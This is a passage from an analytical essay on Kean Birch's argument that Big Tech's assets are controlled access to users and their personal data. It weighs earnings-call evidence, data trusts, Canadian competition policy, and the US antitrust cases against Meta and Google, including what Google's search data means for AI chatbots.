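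This doesn't entirely refute Hwang, because revenue measures what advertisers pay rather than what they get for it, and lending on bad mortgages also grew until shortly before it collapsed. Good years can't test his warning, since it is compatible with all of them, but after several the burden of proof has shifted to those who expect the crash. Meta has had a different problem with rising costs. In the second quarter of 2026, the operating profit of its apps fell by 6 percent although advertising revenue rose by 27 percent, because costs grew even faster.

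The figures also bear on whether investors value users or data. The number of people using Meta's apps each day grew by only 3 percent in the year to June 2026, so nearly all of the rise in revenue came from earning more per person. In an August 2026 research note, *Meta postQ*, Sharma and Kyal (2026) attribute the strength of the advertising business to AI-driven improvements in engagement and ad targeting. Targeting relies on data about people. In the invented example, control over access keeps $N$ high, while data helps to raise $p$, which has recently accounted for most of the growth in revenue.

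### How much does the silence prove?

Word counts from earnings calls can mislead as a measure of what matters to a company. Fortune (2023) found that executives on Meta's July 2023 call mentioned AI 63 times, the metaverse 11 times and "social" 3 times, although social networking was a major part of Meta's business. People on these calls talk about what is new or in doubt, and Fortune cautions that the counts also depend on what analysts choose to ask.

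"Personal data" is a legal term, used in European privacy law, and businesspeople often call the same thing something else. In the list of risks attached to its results, Meta names "our dependency on data signals" alongside its ability to keep users and their engagement. Meta is telling investors that its business depends on data, but a search of the list for "personal data" would find nothing.

Executives may also avoid the phrase on purpose. Lawyers, regulators and journalists can listen to earnings calls, and they could quote a chief executive who described customers' personal data as the company's most valuable asset. Analysts have little reason to ask about it. AdExchanger, a trade publication on digital advertising, observes that analysts often "aren't really trying to uncover the truth" in the way that journalists are, even though executives have a legal duty to be truthful on the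 calls. Cochrane's cancelled interviews might have shown whether executives didn't use the phrase out of caution or lack of interest.

Analysts may in fact care about data and use user metrics as shorthand for it. Barchart, a financial data site, tells investors that Meta's average revenue per user can be "a proxy" for how much advertisers value its audience and its ability to target them. An analyst who asks why that number went up is indirectly asking about data.

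In the Duke University summary, Birch and his co-authors also treat the near absence of "personal data" from the calls as an illustration that Big Tech can't legally own it. That inference doesn't hold, because the firms can't own users either, yet they talk about users all the time. The legal claim may well be right, but it needs legal evidence.

Birch hasn't stuck to the distinction between users and data. The 2023 briefing opens by calling personal data "the defining asset of the digital economy", and a few pages later it states that to Meta and Alphabet, "users are assets". The two statements are compatible if the asset is controlled access to people, with data as one of the things that make the access valuable. The Duke University summary also treats users and data as related, describing user metrics as "a particular kind of data". A record of what one identifiable person clicked is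 personal data, and a firm gets a user metric by adding up millions of such records. The earnings calls therefore support a narrower finding than "users, not data", namely that investors price the totals and pay little attention to the individual records.

*Data Enclaves* develops the argument furthest but adds little evidence on this point. In his 2025 review, Bilal praises the book's theory but finds it "relatively light on empirical details" beyond a few cases, such as Google's advertising system and the dating app Tinder's discriminatory pricing. He would have liked to see how different ways of valuing data work across industries. The 2021 study, which draws on accounts and earnings calls, is still the better source of evidence.

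### The numbers that firms choose to publish

Researchers at University College London argued in 2021 that US disclosure rules let Big Tech withhold many user metrics, which investors might expect to see if users are the asset. Two of them, Mazzucato and Strauss (2022), wrote that the firms had been able to "obscure most of their financial and operating data", and that this was a major reason for their growth. In a follow-up article, *Regulating Big Tech*, Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues (2023) found that the firms' 10-Ks, the annual reports that US regulators require, disclose little about their free services, how many people use them and how the firms make money from them. Free services are easy to leave out because the reports are organized around sales, and these services have no sales of their own.

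Firms published little about either their data or their users, and analysts asked about the users, which gives Birch's case some support. This lack of disclosure also means that outsiders, including Birch and his co-authors, see only the metrics a firm is willing to release, and its managers may rely on different ones.

Meta now publishes how many people use its apps each day, and how much the number of ads shown and the average price per ad have grown. The daily figure, 3.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, combines Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, so readers can't tell from it whether one of them is losing users. Meta also points readers to a separate discussion of the limits of its user counts.

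Alphabet publishes less. Its quarterly filing gives the percentage changes in paid clicks, advertisements shown and their prices, but its October 2026 earnings release omitted even those. It does announce some milestones, as when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. In the filing, Alphabet defines paid clicks as "engagement by users", and the cost per click as the average amount it charges advertisers "for each engagement".

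## What does Birch say governments should do?

Birch thinks most governments have relied on the wrong kind of law. In the 2023 briefing, Birch calls the usual approach to privacy "post hoc", or after the fact. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people rights over their data but don't always deal with how firms turn it into an asset. After a person clicks "I agree", the firm still holds the records, writes the terms and decides what to build next. Birch cites the law professor Frank Pasquale, who thinks societies should decide which digital technologies they want before anyone develops them.

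This criticism is slightly unfair to the GDPR, which requires a firm to have a legal ground before it collects personal data and to assess risky uses in advance. But consent is one of those grounds, and a firm that people find hard to leave can easily get it.

Canada's government proposed a privacy law, Bill C-27, in June 2022. That month, Birch published a National Post column headlined "Digital charter bill will do little to protect Canadians' personal data". His prediction was never tested, because the bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

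### Parasitic innovation

Governments often hesitate to regulate technology firms for fear of slowing innovation. Birch argues in *Data Enclaves* that much of this innovation is parasitic and does little for anyone but the firm. Birch's essay for the Transnational Institute, *There are no markets anymore* (2023), gives examples that fit this description. Designers introduced endless scrolling because companies knew that it kept people looking at their screens. Some websites use their cookie notices to hide requests for data they don't need. Food-delivery apps have undermined the restaurants they depend on.

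A government therefore has to judge a digital industry by who benefits from it, not by how much it innovates. This is harder because the same product can help some people and harm others. For example, a social media feed that keeps a teenager up until two in the morning may also let her grandmother see family photos.

### "There are no markets anymore"

The essay's title refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can know what millions of people want and can do, but that market prices combine this scattered knowledge. Birch replies that Big Tech now collects much of this information, keeps it private and sells access to it. These firms also write the rules for trading on their platforms and can exclude whoever they like.

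His main example is an allegation by Texas and 16 other states about Google's auctions for advertising space. Google said it ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The states allege that under a secret programme called Project Bernanke, Google paid publishers as if the third-highest bid had set the price.

In the states' illustration, two advertisers using Google's buying tool bid $19 and $18, and a third, using a rival's tool, bids $9. The price should be $18, of which Google takes a 20 percent fee and the publisher gets $14.40. Under Bernanke, Google ignores the $18 bid when it works out the publisher's share, so the price falls to $9 and the publisher gets $7.20. Google puts the difference into a pool, which it uses to raise other bids made through its own tool so that they beat bids from rival tools.

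If the allegation is true, Google was deciding the result while the bids and prices looked like a market. Competition law is usually based on the assumption that a market exists and will recover once a firm stops misbehaving. Birch thinks there may be no market left to recover, and concludes that regulators who go back to their "outdated ways of understanding the world" will fail.

The example does not fully support the title. People can call the auction rigged only because they know how an honest one works, and courts have long dealt with rigged markets. In a separate US case over Google's advertising technology, a federal judge in Virginia ordered changes to stop Google favouring its own services over rivals', according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. But the judge refused to break up the business, so Google can still act for buyers and sellers while running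 the auction between them, which is what Birch objects to.

### Paying people for their data

Eric Posner and Glen Weyl argued in *Radical Markets* (2018) that firms should pay people for their data. Some Facebook users have made a related claim in court, alleging that Facebook's monopoly let it take their data without compensation. In June 2026 they were trying to revive their lawsuit on appeal (MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026)).

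Birch objects that one person's data is worth very little. Meta's profits support this. Its apps earned about $29 per daily user in 2025, so giving all of it away would have paid each user about 8 cents a day. The payments would probably also be unequal, since advertisers pay more to reach people with more to spend.

He also points out that firms can learn about a person from other people's data. Imagine Maria refuses all tracking and uses no social network. Three of her colleagues let a firm's app read their phone contacts, which include Maria's number and her employer's name, and all three have been searching for new jobs. Suppose 1 in 20 people in the city is job-hunting, but the figure is 1 in 2 among people with three job-hunting colleagues. The firm can then estimate a 50 percent chance that Maria is job-hunting too, and sell that estimate to recruiters.

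This also helps explain why each person's data is so cheap. If a firm can learn half of what it wants to know about Maria from her colleagues, it has less reason to pay her for the rest. If she refuses to sell, she gives up the money without getting much more privacy.

In the Transnational Institute essay, Birch doubts that anyone could work out who should own which personal data. If Maria's phone number is in three colleagues' address books, it isn't obvious whether she or they should be paid for it. In theory, each person would decide whether to sell, but a platform with billions of users would set the price, and people who need the money would find it hardest to refuse.

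### Data trusts and the test of social benefit

A data trust is an institution that holds many people's data and controls access to it on their behalf. It could bargain with a platform far better than Maria could. In the briefing, Birch worries that a trust might make Big Tech pay but still let it do whatever it wants with the data. He is a bit more hopeful in the essay, where he suggests that public agencies could run trusts and supervise how firms use the data.

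The trustees would then decide, and people would have to trust them. A trust run by the state would also give officials a huge store of records about citizens, a risk that Birch gives little attention. He mentions member-controlled cooperatives as a more local alternative but expects them to take a lot of work to run.

Barbara Prainsack's proposal, as Birch summarizes it, draws on the study of health data. A trust would hold personal data as a social asset and allow only uses with a direct and identifiable benefit to society. The public could also rule out particular uses, such as profiling marginalized groups. Birch presents this as the more collective and "solidaristic" option.

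It is also the best answer to the problem of inference, because it controls what firms do with data regardless of whose data it is. A rule against selling predictions of who will soon quit would protect Maria, who never signed anything.

The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. Ethics committees make similar judgments about medical studies, one proposal at a time, but an advertising system makes an enormous number of decisions every day, so a trust would have to approve whole categories of use. If it counted targeted advertisements for a local bakery as a social benefit, most advertising would pass, but if it didn't, Google and Facebook would lose the business that pays for their free services. Birch doesn't say which uses he would count as a benefit.

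A trust also would not control the data that firms already hold. A legislature would have to make them hand it over or apply the same test to privately held data, and either step would start a much bigger political fight than setting up the trust.

### Canada's competition law

In March 2023, weeks after Birch told readers to think "beyond the market", he and 'Damola Adediji, a doctoral candidate at the University of Ottawa, published *Rethinking Canada's Competition Policy in the Digital Economy* and submitted it to a federal review. York University's *Report tackles big tech, personal data collection ahead of Canada's competition policy* (2023) describes it as an analysis of investigations and reforms around the world that Canada could learn from. Birch and Adediji want Canadian competition law to take account of the mass collection of personal data. They argue that large data holdings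 make a platform more useful, which attracts more users and locks them in, so start-ups struggle to compete.

Birch had presented the survey behind the report at a workshop in January, which he hosted with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *Rethinking Canada's Competition Policy in a Digital Economy* (2023) records what participants proposed after looking at the foreign examples, though they didn't all agree on it:

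- a specialist regulator for the digital economy, along with studies of how digital markets work
- rules that let people take their data to another service (portability) and make rival services work together (interoperability)
- standard accounting for data, and a review of the data involved when companies merge
- a public data utility, which would start with the government's own records and make them available to Canadian firms

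Most of these measures tell firms how to run their ecosystems rather than relying on a market to repair itself, which makes Birch's interest in competition law easier to reconcile with his essay. The proposals can also conflict with each other. Participants noted that when New York City moved to make delivery apps share customer data with restaurants, the companies objected on privacy grounds. The objection may have been self-serving, but the rule would have given more businesses access to the data.

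Other Canadians doubted that Big Tech needed special rules. In *Calibrating Competition Policy for the Digital Age*, a C.D. Howe Institute study published shortly before the York report, Schwanen (2023) accepts that data and network effects can make a firm hard to challenge. He argues that authorities should decide from the facts of each case whether this harms anyone, under rules that apply to every company. He opposes preventive rules for a few large firms, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, because their competitors could continue the same practices. He would give the competition authority better tools for monitoring online markets and make it easier for harmed businesses to sue.

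Melanie Aitken, Canada's competition commissioner from 2009 to 2012, had made the point more bluntly a year earlier, in response to a separate study of data and dominance by Vivic Research. She said that growing big by competing to collect data is "not bad in and of itself" and becomes bad only when a company abuses its position (Hemmadi, 2022, *Reform competition rules to address data-driven dominance, innovation department told*). She added that competition law is poorly suited to fixing privacy problems.

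Aitken and Birch also disagree about takeovers. Birch repeats the US congressional investigation's finding that investors avoid start-ups that challenge Big Tech because they expect Big Tech firms to buy them. Aitken thinks some start-ups exist only because investors hoped for such a sale. Both can be true, since the prospect of a sale encourages people to found companies that a Big Tech firm would want to buy, but discourages them from trying to replace that firm.

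Canada has changed its Competition Act since then. Public Policy Forum's *Why Canada's economy needs more competition* calls the changes long overdue but asks for a law that would force companies to sell parts of their business in concentrated markets, including digital services.

### The case against Meta

American courts have been doing what Schwanen recommends by examining the evidence one company at a time. The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and in 2023 Birch thought Facebook might have to sell both as a result.

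Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had to show that "personal social networking" was a market separate from social media in general, and that Meta still had monopoly power in it (Rosner and Jacobson, *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals*, 2025). Boasberg ruled that it had shown neither. He found that Meta competes with YouTube and TikTok (Bloomberg, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026).

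Birch could take this as proof that competition law addresses the wrong question, since the ruling depended on how the market was defined rather than on what Meta controls. But the ruling is also a problem for his argument, because if people can easily spend their evening on TikTok instead, Meta's enclave isn't as closed as he suggests.

The FTC has appealed, arguing that it only had to prove that Meta was a monopoly when the case began (MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*). It was still pressing the appeal in October 2026 (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)). Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the US agencies' record in trying to break up large technology companies at no wins and three losses.

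### Sharing Google's search data

The government had more success in its search case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying phone makers, carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default under exclusive agreements. Google paid them more than $26 billion in 2021.

In the remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) explains how the payments kept rivals weak. Default placement brought searches to Google, which produced data that improved its results and advertising. Better results attracted more users, and advertising revenue paid for the next round of deals. People entered nine times as many searches on Google as on all its rivals combined. Analysts compared 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing in one week and found that 93 percent appeared only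 on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

This is good evidence for a large part of Birch's argument. Mehta calls the volume of searches and user data "the essential raw material" of a search engine, and Google got much of it by paying for access to users. Control over users produced the data, which then helped Google keep them.

Mehta treated the data as a "fruit" of Google's illegal conduct and ordered the company to share some of it with "qualified competitors". These competitors will get a single snapshot of information from Google's index, its database of web pages. The snapshot shows which pages Google has found, when it last visited them and how likely each is to be spam, but competitors will have to collect the pages themselves. They will also get some data on what people search for and click on, but no advertising data. The judgment lasts six years.

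Google must also announce important changes to its search advertising auctions, so that it can't secretly adjust the auctions to raise prices. This addresses the kind of secrecy Birch complains about in the Bernanke example.

The remedy does little to change how Google gets users. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement as long as the deals aren't exclusive. He feared that banning the payments would hurt phone makers and smaller browsers that depend on the money, and said he might reconsider if competition doesn't return. Google can therefore keep outbidding its rivals for new users, even as it shares some of its existing user data with them.

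The data sharing ordered in the Google search case is also far from what Birch and Prainsack have in mind. A company qualifies by showing that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and it doesn't have to show a social benefit. According to Courthouse News' *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy for Google search* (2025), recipients may not share or sell the data unless they obtain an exception through a technical committee. So the court partly answered Birch's question about data trusts, but its aim was to protect competition, and the people who typed the searches don't get to choose who receives the data.

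Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop the payments (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)), while Google wants it to throw out the monopoly verdict (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). They have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

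### Does personal data give Big Tech a lead in AI?

In the briefing, Birch warns that data monopolies give Big Tech a "huge first-mover advantage" in AI, because developers need large datasets to train their systems. If so, governments would have to act before these firms came to dominate AI too. For this reason, some participants at the CIGI workshop feared that competition reform was already too late.

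Mehta's findings don't support the strong version of this claim. He describes generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as "highly competitive", with many new entrants and plenty of capital. OpenAI, which is not one of Birch's five firms, estimated that it had about 85 percent of US use in December 2024, against 7 percent for Google's Gemini. In March 2025 Google put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app at about 140 million. Google should have been ahead if a good chatbot depended mainly on records of people's searches and clicks.

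Google considered using those records in the first and broadest stage of training its basic Gemini models, but decided against it because the benefit didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Chatbot developers need a great deal of text, but most of it isn't records of who clicked on what.

Search data matters more when a chatbot answers questions about current events or obscure subjects. Developers then connect the chatbot to a search index, a technique called grounding. Witnesses told the court that a newcomer could fairly soon build an index good enough for 80 percent of searches, but that the other 20 percent, which need rare and specific pages, were much harder. Google has an advantage in those harder searches, and it built its index partly with data from its users.

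Google's control of access to people may be a bigger advantage. It can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone. Mehta saw this risk and extended the ban on exclusive deals to Gemini. May (2025) reports in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* that Mehta refused Google's request for looser rules on its AI products when he settled the final terms in December 2025.
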